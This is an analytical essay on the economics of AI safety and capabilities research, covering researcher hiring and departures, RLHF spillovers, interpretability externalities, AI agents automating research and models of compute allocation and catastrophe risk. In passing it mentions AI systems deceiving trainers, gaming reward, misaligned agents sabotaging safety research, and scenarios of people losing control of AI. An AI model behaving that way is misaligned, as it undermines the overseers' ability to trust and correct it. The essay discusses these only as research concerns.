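Recent hiring shows that laboratories can take in new people quickly. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, cites a count in which Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150 percent in a year. At least 60 percent of the researchers there at the end of that year must therefore have arrived during it, and the company still produced leading models. By the same count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

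Much of this hiring only moves researchers from one AI company to another. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports data on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. DeepMind still hired about two people for each one it lost, down from about twelve in 2023. In China, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team within a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

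High pay suggests that even ordinary researchers are not plentiful. In *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, 智能涌现's report on the Chinese market, a researcher at a large company says ordinary algorithm researchers now won't accept less than 2 million yuan a year (about $280,000), double the figure a year earlier. Doctoral interns can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day. Offers like these should bring in more students, but only after some years.

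The shortage is far worse among top researchers. A headhunter in the same report estimates that about 200 people in China can lead the initial training of a large model. The head of recruiting at Cursor, which makes programming tools, said on a podcast that he looks for the 50 people in the world who can do a given job well, according to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026). Recruiters have reasons to exaggerate scarcity, but companies' behaviour fits their claims. Meta reportedly offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million in 2025, though a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received one.

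Sought-after AI researchers have knowledge and skills that aren't in published papers. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) mentions a sense of which ideas are worth trying, practice at managing very large experiments, and the power to attract other leading scientists. A training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so someone who has seen one fail can save a company from an expensive mistake. A researcher who joins a rival spreads this know-how, which may speed up the field, while one who leaves for safety research stops applying it to capabilities.

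High pay does not prove that a researcher is irreplaceable. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues argue that established companies also hire researchers to drive up the salaries newer competitors must pay. 宁 similarly thinks that companies set top salaries by what they would lose if a rival hired the person. If so, part of the salary reflects competition between companies, and when a researcher leaves AI altogether, no rival gains and the field loses less than the salary suggests.

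Nobody has measured v, the share of a departing researcher's contribution that nobody replaces, for AI. For ordinary researchers, 0.3 to 0.7 seems plausible over a year or two, with lower values later as the pay draws more students into the field. For the few hundred people who can direct the largest projects, 0.7 to 1 is more likely. Even for them, v applies only to what they added beyond the next-best use of the same chips.

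### Resigning alone, resigning together, and reassignment

In the supply-and-demand formula, v is the same whether one person leaves or a hundred, as long as the elasticities stay the same, but for rare skills they would change. If one of 200 people who can lead a large training run resigns, the employer can try to hire one of the others, but if 100 resign together, half the employers who need such a person must go without or promote someone less experienced.

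When a group resigns from a laboratory, it also takes away knowledge its members share. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust and long-standing teams, so frequent departures can interrupt projects. One prominent departure can also prompt others. The first person's effect is then larger than the loss of their own work, but those who follow may go to a rival.

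A laboratory that reassigns its own staff avoids replacement, because it removes the post along with the person. In the earlier example, 100 people left but employers still wanted to fill their posts, so pay rose and newcomers arrived. If the employers also close those 100 posts, supply and demand fall by the same amount, pay doesn't change, and no newcomers arrive. The field shrinks by 100 whatever the elasticities, so v is 1.

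The laboratory can also move chips. The table shows the effect of 20 people leaving a capabilities staff of 1,000, using the earlier middle estimates of 0.2 for a_c and 0.75 for λ.

| What happens | Slowdown in the laboratory's capabilities research |
|---|---|
| 20 people resign and v is 0.5 | 0.2% |
| The laboratory moves 20 people to safety but not their chips | 0.4% |
| The laboratory moves 20 people and 2% of its experimental compute | 1.5% |

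Managers do reassign researchers. Nolan relays a Financial Times report that DeepMind reassigned most of the researchers behind AlphaFold2, its system for predicting protein structures, within about a year. Some moved to projects related to Gemini, Google's main commercial model, and others to areas such as genomics and nuclear fusion. Thirteen of the paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind, so a company that closes a post can't make the person accept a new one. A competitor may also expand to win the customers that a slower laboratory loses, which would lower v across the field.

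### Does one person's refusal matter?

People who think leaving capabilities work doesn't matter can point to how small the effect is. Suppose dangerous AI is three years away, there are 20,000 capabilities researchers, and a_c is 0.2, meaning that 1% fewer researchers slows progress by about 0.2%. If one average researcher leaves and nobody makes up the work, dangerous AI arrives about 16 minutes later. If others make up half the work (v = 0.5), the delay is eight minutes. For a graduate student whose work has little to do with frontier systems, it is close to zero. Avoiding all capabilities work can also hold the student back, because trying to improve a model teaches skills that safety research needs. A student who does this work can still decide not to publish anything that looks dangerous.

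Those who favor refusing capabilities work reply that small effects still count and that many refusals add up. Almost no single safety researcher visibly changes the outcome either, so dismissing refusal because its effect is small would also mean dismissing the choice to join safety research. Students can also learn by reproducing published results, without advancing the frontier. If nobody makes up the work, losing a researcher worth fifty average colleagues delays capabilities progress by about 13 hours.

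This reply is right in principle, but the size of the effect still matters when choosing between options. If the safety field has 1,000 people and an a_s of 0.3, one average safety researcher advances it by about eight hours over the same three years. That is 30 times the delay caused by leaving capabilities research, even if nobody fills the vacancy. Refusing capabilities work therefore achieves little unless the person does something useful instead.

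A more serious objection is that resignations change who stays behind. Suppose the fifth of capabilities researchers who worry most about AI resigned. If nobody replaced them, capabilities research would slow by about 4 percent, a delay of seven weeks over three years. The remaining staff would be less worried on average, and perhaps less willing to stop a dangerous project or listen to safety colleagues. Whether the delay is worth that depends on how much influence the researchers who left had. A researcher who could get a risky training run postponed by two months would do more by staying, but one whom managers ignore would lose little influence by leaving.

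A replacement may also be someone who would otherwise have joined safety. If this is true for one in thirty vacancies, the loss to safety is as large as the benefit of leaving all thirty unfilled. This could easily happen, because people with the right skills often consider both kinds of job. A capabilities researcher who resigns can reduce the risk by helping to recruit for safety from the same group of candidates.

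## Does safety research also speed up capabilities?

Some safety research also speeds up capabilities, but seldom enough to cancel the benefit. Under the middle estimates used so far, a new safety researcher lowers the pace of safety relative to capabilities only if their work also speeds up capabilities research as much as 30 extra capabilities researchers would. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers developed and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

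A spillover is progress in one field caused by work in the other, and safety research can produce spillovers into capabilities in several ways. A safety method may make a product more useful, which attracts customers and investors. A tool for explaining a model may also help improve it. People who train in safety research may later take capabilities jobs. A company that trusts its safety measures may release a stronger model sooner.

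### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Safety researchers wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to teach models goals that nobody can write down as a formula, but it also makes models better products because they do what people want. To train a chatbot with RLHF, a company pays people to compare pairs of the chatbot's answers. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well with the reward model.

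Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), about two months after ChatGPT came out. The main argument is that researchers learn most by building the simple solution first. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if someone did it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, need the same components. Once RLHF existed, people could study its failures in real models instead of arguing about them.

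Christiano also thought RLHF research had sped up capabilities only slightly, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would soon have developed RLHF or something equally good. He argued that keeping AI unhelpful to slow it down might also backfire, because people would underestimate what models could do and then speed up development abruptly when they found out.

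In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic attributed about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research to ChatGPT, because it raised OpenAI's value and started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of the total. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that such an increase would bring human-level AI one or two weeks closer, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole would bring it one to four weeks closer. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, since more of it would go directly into building general AI.

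It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that people rated highly and the next version with RLHF. Christiano called the second version's improvement over the first real but modest, and commenters pointed out that the two may have differed in other ways. Then Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users. The critic took this as a sign of what companies could sell without RLHF, but this interpretation relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Other companies have since adopted RLHF, which supports both sides because it suggests that the method is valuable and that someone would have developed it anyway.

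Another commenter argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if not. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters. If others would have produced the same method two years later, the early start gives safety two extra years of benefit and capabilities two extra years of faster progress. The fact that others would have developed the method eventually makes both effects smaller but doesn't change which is larger.

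Suppose dangerous AI was ten years away in 2023. Arriving four weeks early would shorten that time by 0.8 percent, and arriving ten weeks early (Christiano's two weeks multiplied by the critic's five) would shorten it by 1.9 percent. To make up for this, RLHF had to add roughly the same percentage to what people would know about safety when dangerous AI arrived, or perhaps two or three times as much if the last weeks are the most productive. That seems achievable if methods built on RLHF will work on much stronger systems. Some critics think they won't, and Christiano agrees that this would be a powerful argument against the work, since most of the benefit would disappear.

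### The ratio test

Alignment researchers have debated a general test in online forums. Suppose a paper adds *a* units of alignment and *c* units of capabilities, while the rest of the world produces R units of alignment for each unit of capabilities. Dangerous AI arrives once capabilities reach C units. Without the paper, the world has RC units of alignment by then. With the paper, the rest of the world produces only C − c units of capabilities before the danger arrives, so the total is

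$$R(C - c) + a = RC + (a - Rc)$$

The paper helps if a/c is greater than R. For example, if R is 0.1 and C is 100, a paper that adds 1 unit of alignment and 2 of capabilities has a ratio of 0.5, well above R, and raises total alignment from 10 to 10.8.

But the paper may not change the outcome. If making dangerous AI safe takes A = 50 units of alignment, 10.8 is no better than 10. A small addition helps only if the thresholds or the world's ratio are uncertain, because then it has some chance of changing the outcome.

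Uncertainty about R also makes the test stricter. The paper can change the outcome only if RC turns out to be close to A, that is, if R is close to A/C. The paper's ratio should therefore exceed A/C, whatever the world's average ratio appears to be, meaning the paper must solve a larger share of the remaining alignment problem than of the remaining capabilities problem. If A is 50, the paper in the example solves 2 percent of each and neither helps nor harms. If A is 80, it does harm. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard should therefore hold back some papers that an optimist would publish.

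Both versions assume that progress adds up. This is reasonable if safety consists of many separate problems and each solution reduces the work left. If Wentworth is right that work away from the central bottleneck is wasted, most papers have an *a* of zero, and any spillover makes them harmful.

A paper can also pass the test and still leave less time before dangerous AI. Suppose a method adds as much safety knowledge as the whole field produces in three months, but brings dangerous AI one month closer. Safety research gains two months on net, but governments have one month less to pass laws, and the serial work Soares describes loses a month that extra researchers can't replace. People who expect alignment research to fall far short at anything like its present ratio should care more about time than about the ratio.

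Christiano expects some of the time lost to faster AI progress to be regained, because faster progress now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. If losing a month today adds half a month near the end, and time then is twice as useful for safety, safety loses nothing overall. Nobody has shown that lost time is regained at this rate. Christiano also argues, more simply, that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people in AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so spillovers from their work should account for a small part of total progress.

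### Measuring spillovers in researchers

To make that reply exact, let k be the number of average capabilities researchers whose work one safety researcher's spillover equals. (This k has nothing to do with the one used earlier for a mover's potential in safety.) When m people move from capabilities to safety, the change in relative pace becomes

$$\Delta \ln R \approx a_s \frac{q\,m}{L_s} + (v - k)\,a_c \frac{m}{L_c}$$

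Spillovers put back some of the capabilities work that the move takes away. If k is greater than v, capabilities research speeds up overall. Newcomers from outside AI take no capabilities work away, so v is zero for them, and they raise the relative pace as long as

$$k < q \times \frac{a_s}{a_c} \times \frac{L_c}{L_s}$$

With a q of 1, elasticities of 0.3 and 0.2, and 20 capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the limit is 30. It falls to 15 if the ratio is 10 to 1 and rises to 45 if it is 30 to 1. The table shows the effect of adding 100 newcomers to a safety field of 1,000 when dangerous AI is three years away.

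| k | Pace of safety | Pace of capabilities | Relative pace | Dangerous AI arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.9% | no change | +2.9% | no change |
| 1 | +2.9% | +0.1% | +2.8% | 1 day |
| 5 | +2.9% | +0.5% | +2.4% | 5 days |
| 30 | +2.9% | +2.8% | about the same | 30 days |

A pioneer's k can be far above 30. Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent from 2017 to 2020. If the figure was 0.3 percent and the field had 5,000 capabilities researchers, his k was about 75. But he was not an average safety researcher, and the field was still tiny. His work raised the relative pace if it sped up safety research by more than 0.3 percent, which seems very likely unless RLHF was a dead end.

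People who leave safety for capabilities also add to k. If 20 of every 100 people trained in safety later spent equally long in capabilities jobs they would not otherwise have had, k would rise by about 0.2. A few of them could matter far more. Dario Amodei, who managed Christiano at OpenAI and persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first RLHF project, later co-founded Anthropic. If people from the safety field made it possible to start a leading AI company, they affected capabilities much more than a headcount would show. This is probably less likely to happen again, because investors and other researchers now take human-level AI seriously without help from the safety field.

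### Tools and findings

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) found little evidence that interpretability had helped capabilities, although understanding how a machine works usually makes it easier to improve. The paper reported no known case in which an attempt to make a network easier to understand had also made it more capable. But two capabilities papers were motivated by Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

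*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examined Hungry Hungry Hippos, a network design that drew on interpretability findings. It concluded that the design would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because it was unlikely to become standard. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that interpretability has had a larger influence on capabilities. It credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to earlier ones, with "numerous fundamental improvements". But the essay counts any informal analysis as interpretability, so these improvements can't all be attributed to safety research.

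Spillovers from interpretability research to capabilities may have been small only because interpretability did not yet work very well. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* predicts that they will grow in proportion to the field's usefulness for alignment, so both would rise as the field succeeds. Stephen Casper, a researcher quoted in the paper, adds that many methods that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse.

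Researchers can lower k by choosing who sees their results. The same essay suggests showing risky findings to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. It rates basic insights into how networks work as the riskiest, methods that only detect something in a model as less risky, and further examples of a known finding as hardly risky at all. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* argues against publishing most good interpretability research. The drawback is that outsiders could not build on one another's work the way they did with the J-lens.

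### Trust and earlier release

Greater trust in safety measures can bring stronger systems into use sooner even if capabilities research doesn't speed up. Drivers of safer cars may drive faster, which economists call risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) applies the idea to a laboratory deciding how capable a system to release. With S units of safety work and C units of capability, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in the basic model is e^(−C/S). The laboratory chooses C to maximise

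$$e^{-C/S}\,(C + w)$$

where w is how much better its staff consider life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − w, or zero if S is below w.

Suppose w is 1. With two units of safety work, the laboratory releases one unit of capability and has a 61 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. With four units of safety work, it releases three units of capability, and the chance falls to 47 percent. If it had kept capability at one unit, the chance would have risen to 78 percent.

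This result depends on the laboratory always gaining from more capability. Airlines gain little from flying recklessly, so once air travel was common, further safety work made each flight much safer. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* also objected that AI companies were not holding back for the sake of safety. If they were already moving as fast as they could, better safety measures would not speed them up.

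In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace. Safety work at such a company probably lets it release some models earlier than it otherwise would. Those earlier releases do little harm if the safety work is as effective as managers think, but managers may be too optimistic or may accept risks that the public would not.

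Safety work may also make governments less worried. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) argues that visible failures lead companies and governments to take more precautions, so preventing small failures may delay those precautions. That is a poor reason to leave known faults unfixed, because nobody can ensure that the next failure will be small.

### How better models help safety research

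Advances in capabilities also help safety research. In mid-2017 Christiano tried RLHF on an older type of language model, but the results were not promising enough to scale up. A bigger team completed the first such project in 2019, when language models were much better. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen on systems close to being dangerous, because people can then study real cases of AI deceiving its trainers or gaming its reward. Safety researchers don't have to build those systems themselves, however. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that they leave general capabilities to others and concentrate on improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

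It also doesn't mean that faster capabilities research helps safety. At each level of capability, safety researchers have the same models to study whether those models arrive early or late, but faster progress gives them less time before the next level. Suppose each generation of models lets them make ten discoveries a month. They make 60 if the next generation comes after six months, but only 50 if it comes after five. Faster progress does no harm only if they run out of things to learn before the next generation arrives. If each generation offered 40 discoveries, they would finish in four months either way.

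Safety researchers probably still have much to learn from today's models, given the many untried problems that Google DeepMind's interpretability team described. If they had already learned all they could, safety would advance in step with capabilities, as supporters of a race to human-level AI suggest.

Stronger models can also do some of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that they may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure.

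### Which safety work has a high k?

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, give some hints. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined chat models' results on a dozen capabilities tests into a single score, then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it. A correlation of 1 means the most capable models are also the safest by that benchmark, and −1 means they are the least safe.

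| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Hard science questions used to study how people could supervise stronger AI (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Fair decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
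| Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Companies can raise the scores at the top of the table just by training a larger model, so work that aims to raise those scores is more likely to be capabilities research labeled as safety research. The problems at the bottom of the table get worse as models improve, so they need separate work.

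But these correlations show how capability affects safety scores, whereas k measures how safety work affects capabilities. A better defence against misuse adds almost nothing to a model's abilities, yet it may allow an earlier release. The correlations also depend on details of the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe actions in records of AI agents' work. Models' scores on a test of general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with their overall accuracy on R-Judge, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they correctly cleared. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation with that share had been 0.85. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that safety benchmarks meant to test the same thing often rank models differently, while capabilities benchmarks mostly agree.

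Nobody has measured k, although Gan finds that a regulator loses most by not knowing whether safety work also advances capabilities. The values below are judgements about typical researchers.

| Kind of safety work | k | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, demonstrations of misbehaviour, further examples of known mechanisms | below 0.1 | Gives capabilities researchers little they can use |
| Monitoring, defences against misuse, tests for dangerous abilities | 0.1–1 | Can allow earlier release |
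| Training models to follow instructions, supervising work that people can't easily check, basic findings about how networks learn | 1–10, occasionally far more | Makes models more useful or easier to improve |

Even the highest typical value is well below 30. Work with a high k has another drawback. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for it themselves, and *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* points out that if a charity pays instead, the company can spend the savings on capabilities. Safety then gains almost nothing, while capabilities research gets both the spillover and the extra money. This is less of a problem for work on catastrophic risks that customers wouldn't pay to reduce.

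## What changes when AI agents do much of the research?

An AI laboratory can now add research labour without hiring anyone, by using some of its chips to run AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Moving computing power between capabilities and safety therefore has some of the effect that moving researchers used to have. People still choose the goals and judge the results, so the number of researchers in each field still matters, but the companies that own the chips now have more influence over the relative pace.

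### Chips as a source of labour

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent use a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth a day.

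An agent's running time is a poor measure of its useful work, since it can spend all day on an approach that a good researcher would drop in ten minutes. OpenAI's agents produce more research code than anything else, and they increasingly give technical help and monitor training runs, but high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output. Their success rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers who run experiments ran more of them in August than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had many more chips by then.

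Agents compete with experiments for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1 percent, and OpenAI has not said how large it is now. A laboratory short of chips has to decide whether another hour of computing power is more useful for running an agent or for testing an idea.

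Agents probably also make the departure of an ordinary capabilities researcher matter less, because the laboratory can run more agents to cover some of the routine work. That lowers v, the share of a departed researcher's contribution that nobody replaces. Agents are a poorer replacement for a researcher who decides what the agents should work on.

### Whether people add to agents or multiply them

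How much one more safety researcher contributes depends on how human and AI work combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum essay, contrasts two simple models. In the additive model, people do some of the research, agents do the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative model, people direct and check the agents, so better human understanding makes all the agents' work more useful.

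Suppose a safety field has 1,000 people, and its agents do as much work as another 3,000 people. If 100 people join and the field gets no more chips, research effort rises by 2.5 percent in the additive model and by 10 percent in the multiplicative one. The additive model also gives 10 percent if each newcomer gets as many agents as each existing researcher has.

The essay argues that people who expect AI to do most safety research later implicitly assume the additive model. If the multiplicative model is right, understanding gained today becomes more valuable as agents improve. One commenter replied that human supervision won't limit research for long, and that safety researchers should work on methods for using stronger models without catastrophe, since every other project could then use those models. The essay's author objected that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough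 to tell when a stronger model is safe to use. Another commenter said they found language models useful only for questions they could almost answer on their own, because otherwise they couldn't spot a convincing wrong answer.

For longer tasks, OpenAI's intervention figures currently fit the multiplicative model better than the additive one. If agents come to need less help, the additive model would become more accurate, at least for tasks where a computer can check the result.

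### The feedback from better models to faster research

Better agents speed up the research that produces still better agents. If this feedback is strong enough, AI progress keeps getting faster even when the numbers of researchers and chips stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and they find the condition for it by multiplying three elasticities:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\substack{\text{research effort}\\ \text{to efficiency}}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\substack{\text{capability to}\\ \text{research effort}}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\substack{\text{efficiency to}\\ \text{capability}}} > 1$$

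The 1 is the long-run return to research effort discussed earlier, and the 6.5 comes from comparing models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition holds if ε is above about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

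Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain.

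Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's labour is also only one input to research, so total effort rises by less than their productivity does. Both considerations put the true value further below the threshold. However, 9 percent a point is an average over more than a year, and the effect has been growing. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold, the recent figure would be 9 percent a point under the same assumption.

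*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models the share of research tasks that AI can do separately from the amount of research that AI gets out of each chip. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while automating more tasks alone spreads the same chips across more work. In the model, research therefore accelerates only if both improve fast enough, which happened in 49 percent of simulations with uncertain inputs. The result depended mostly on how fast efficiency improved. Research accelerated in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. The model also ignores shortages of chips for experiments and training, which could prevent an acceleration.

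These results are compatible because the 9 percent describes the feedback up to 2026, while the simulations project what would happen if past trends continued.

### Which field speeds up first

If agents sped up safety and capabilities research by the same proportion, the relative pace would stay the same. A forecast that safety researchers have debated online predicts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before most areas of safety research do. It scores five areas in each field from 1 to 10 on seven criteria, with higher scores for work that agents could speed up more easily. Each score averages the forecaster's judgement with those of three chatbots. The table gives the average for each field.

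| Criterion | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of success or failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour more than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering more than new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate the work | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned agents | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
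| Plenty of existing papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from how easily researchers can tell whether something worked. Without that criterion, safety would score 5.9 and capabilities 6.0. Two areas of safety research, testing models for dangerous abilities (5.9) and control (5.8), score higher than one area of capabilities research, finding better algorithms for initial training (5.4), which needs a lot of computing power. Alignment theory scores lowest, at 4.0. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scores highest, at 7.4.

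One objection is that capabilities research will get harder to check as models improve. When a model can do tasks that take a week, finding out whether its successor is better may also take a week, while many safety experiments can still use short tasks. This doesn't apply to all capabilities research, since engineers can quickly measure whether a model costs less to run. Another objection is that misaligned agents may never sabotage research, but capabilities research still comes out ahead when the risk of sabotage is left out of the comparison. A third is that some safety work gains a lot from large amounts of mediocre output, such as control research, which can use thousands of unremarkable examples of a model trying to insert a flaw into a program.

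The scores are too rough to support a firm prediction, but they suggest a way to help safety research keep up. Researchers can train a known flaw into a model and then have agents try many ways of detecting it. This gives the agents a clear signal of success, much like the one they get when trying to make a program run faster. A method that finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones, so people would have to keep checking that the test measures what they care about.

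### Teaching models the skills that safety research needs

Some safety researchers want to improve the abilities their field needs most from AI models, such as careful reasoning about questions with no answer key. Companies have less reason to train these skills than to train programming. If models acquired these skills before becoming much better at capabilities research, agents could help with alignment theory while people still had time to use the results.

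Critics reply that capabilities researchers also need good judgement on questions with no known answer, such as which new model design to try. A training method that improves philosophical reasoning might improve that judgement too. Asking a model to think step by step once looked like a harmless way to get better answers, but it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Critics also doubt that skill is what agents lack most, because people can't rely on alignment research from an agent they don't trust, however well it reasons.

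Supporters answer that training on a narrow subject usually doesn't improve a model much elsewhere. Speakers of a rare language could make a model far better at debating ethics in that language without improving its debates in English. They add that companies already spend so much on general research ability that a small outside project would add little to it. Both replies are more convincing for collections of examples and tests than for new training methods, which a company could reuse on any subject. In the previous section's terms, k is probably low for a set of recorded philosophical discussions but could be very high for a new way of training models without an answer key.

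### What happens when a laboratory moves its chips

Gan models how moving compute could affect capabilities and safety research. In the model, a laboratory going at full speed uses 45 percent of its chips for customers, 50 percent for capabilities research and 5 percent for safety, and takes 18 months to get from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. The pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute, and better models also make it faster.

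Suppose the laboratory halves the share for capabilities research. Its pace at the start falls to 71 percent of full speed, because the square root of one half is about 0.71. If the total number of chips never changed, the journey would take 7.5 months longer. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory reaches the later stages with more chips, and the delay is only 4.1 months. For any constant share x, the journey takes

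$$T = 12\,\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{18/12}-1}{\sqrt{x/0.5}}\right) \text{ months}$$

| Share of compute for capabilities research | Pace at the start | Length of the journey | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 18.0 months | none |
| 40% | 89% | 19.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 25% | 71% | 22.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 45% | 28.2 months | 10.2 months |
| 5% | 32% | 33.1 months | 15.1 months |

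Safety research responds less to compute in this model. Half of it continues without any dedicated chips, for example because the laboratory learns from watching its released models, and the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety research by 21 percent. If the chips come from capabilities research, that work slows by 5 percent at first, and the relative pace rises by 27 percent. If they come from serving customers, the relative pace rises by 21 percent. As when people moved, most of the effect comes from faster safety research.

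Taking chips from customers for safety research reduces the service they get now. Taking them from capabilities research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and customers can use its chips. In Gan's main case, taking chips from customers is the smaller loss unless capabilities research uses more than 64 percent of all compute. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its capabilities research may exceed that share. At most 27 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers, though the other 73 percent includes free users as well as research.

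A rule that restricts one use of chips also has to specify how the freed chips may be used. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed tighter security on work with its Astra model, and the number of chips used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week. About 85 percent of the freed chips went to work on other models. The restriction therefore hardly reduced total training, although the substitute work may have been less valuable.

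### How much safety compute reduces risk

In Gan's scenario, people permanently lose control of AI 75 percent of the time if the laboratory proceeds at full speed. Raising safety's share of compute to 14.8 percent throughout, and taking the extra compute entirely from customers, cuts the risk to 58 percent. The risk falls further, to 51 percent, for the same loss of service if safety gets more than a third of all compute at the beginning and returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability scale. Acting early works better because early findings protect every later model, and customers lose less while models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

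A more drastic plan delays all capabilities research. The laboratory first uses all its chips for safety, then follows the original path of development. After a year it has four times as many chips, so it can keep the original pace with one-eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety. Gan finds that a version of this plan leaves a risk of 8 percent even when safety research is barely productive enough to keep monthly risk under a regulator's limit. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service, and all of it in the first two years.

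*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three companies. Each wants to reach the goal first and bears only part of the danger it creates for the others. Requiring all three to use 25 percent of their compute for safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. If they instead agreed on the pace of research that was best for them jointly, reaching the goal would take 69 months and the risk would be 4 percent. By the formula above, that means using about 0.06 percent of compute for capabilities research, which is nearly a halt. One company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals slow down less than it does.

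| Policy in Gan's scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% of compute for safety | 75% |
| One laboratory, 14.8% for safety throughout | 58% |
| One laboratory, same cost to customers, most safety work early | 51% |
| One laboratory, all compute for safety first, then the original path | 8% |
| Three rivals, each required to use 25% for safety | 54% |
| Three rivals sharing the pace that is jointly best for them | 4% |

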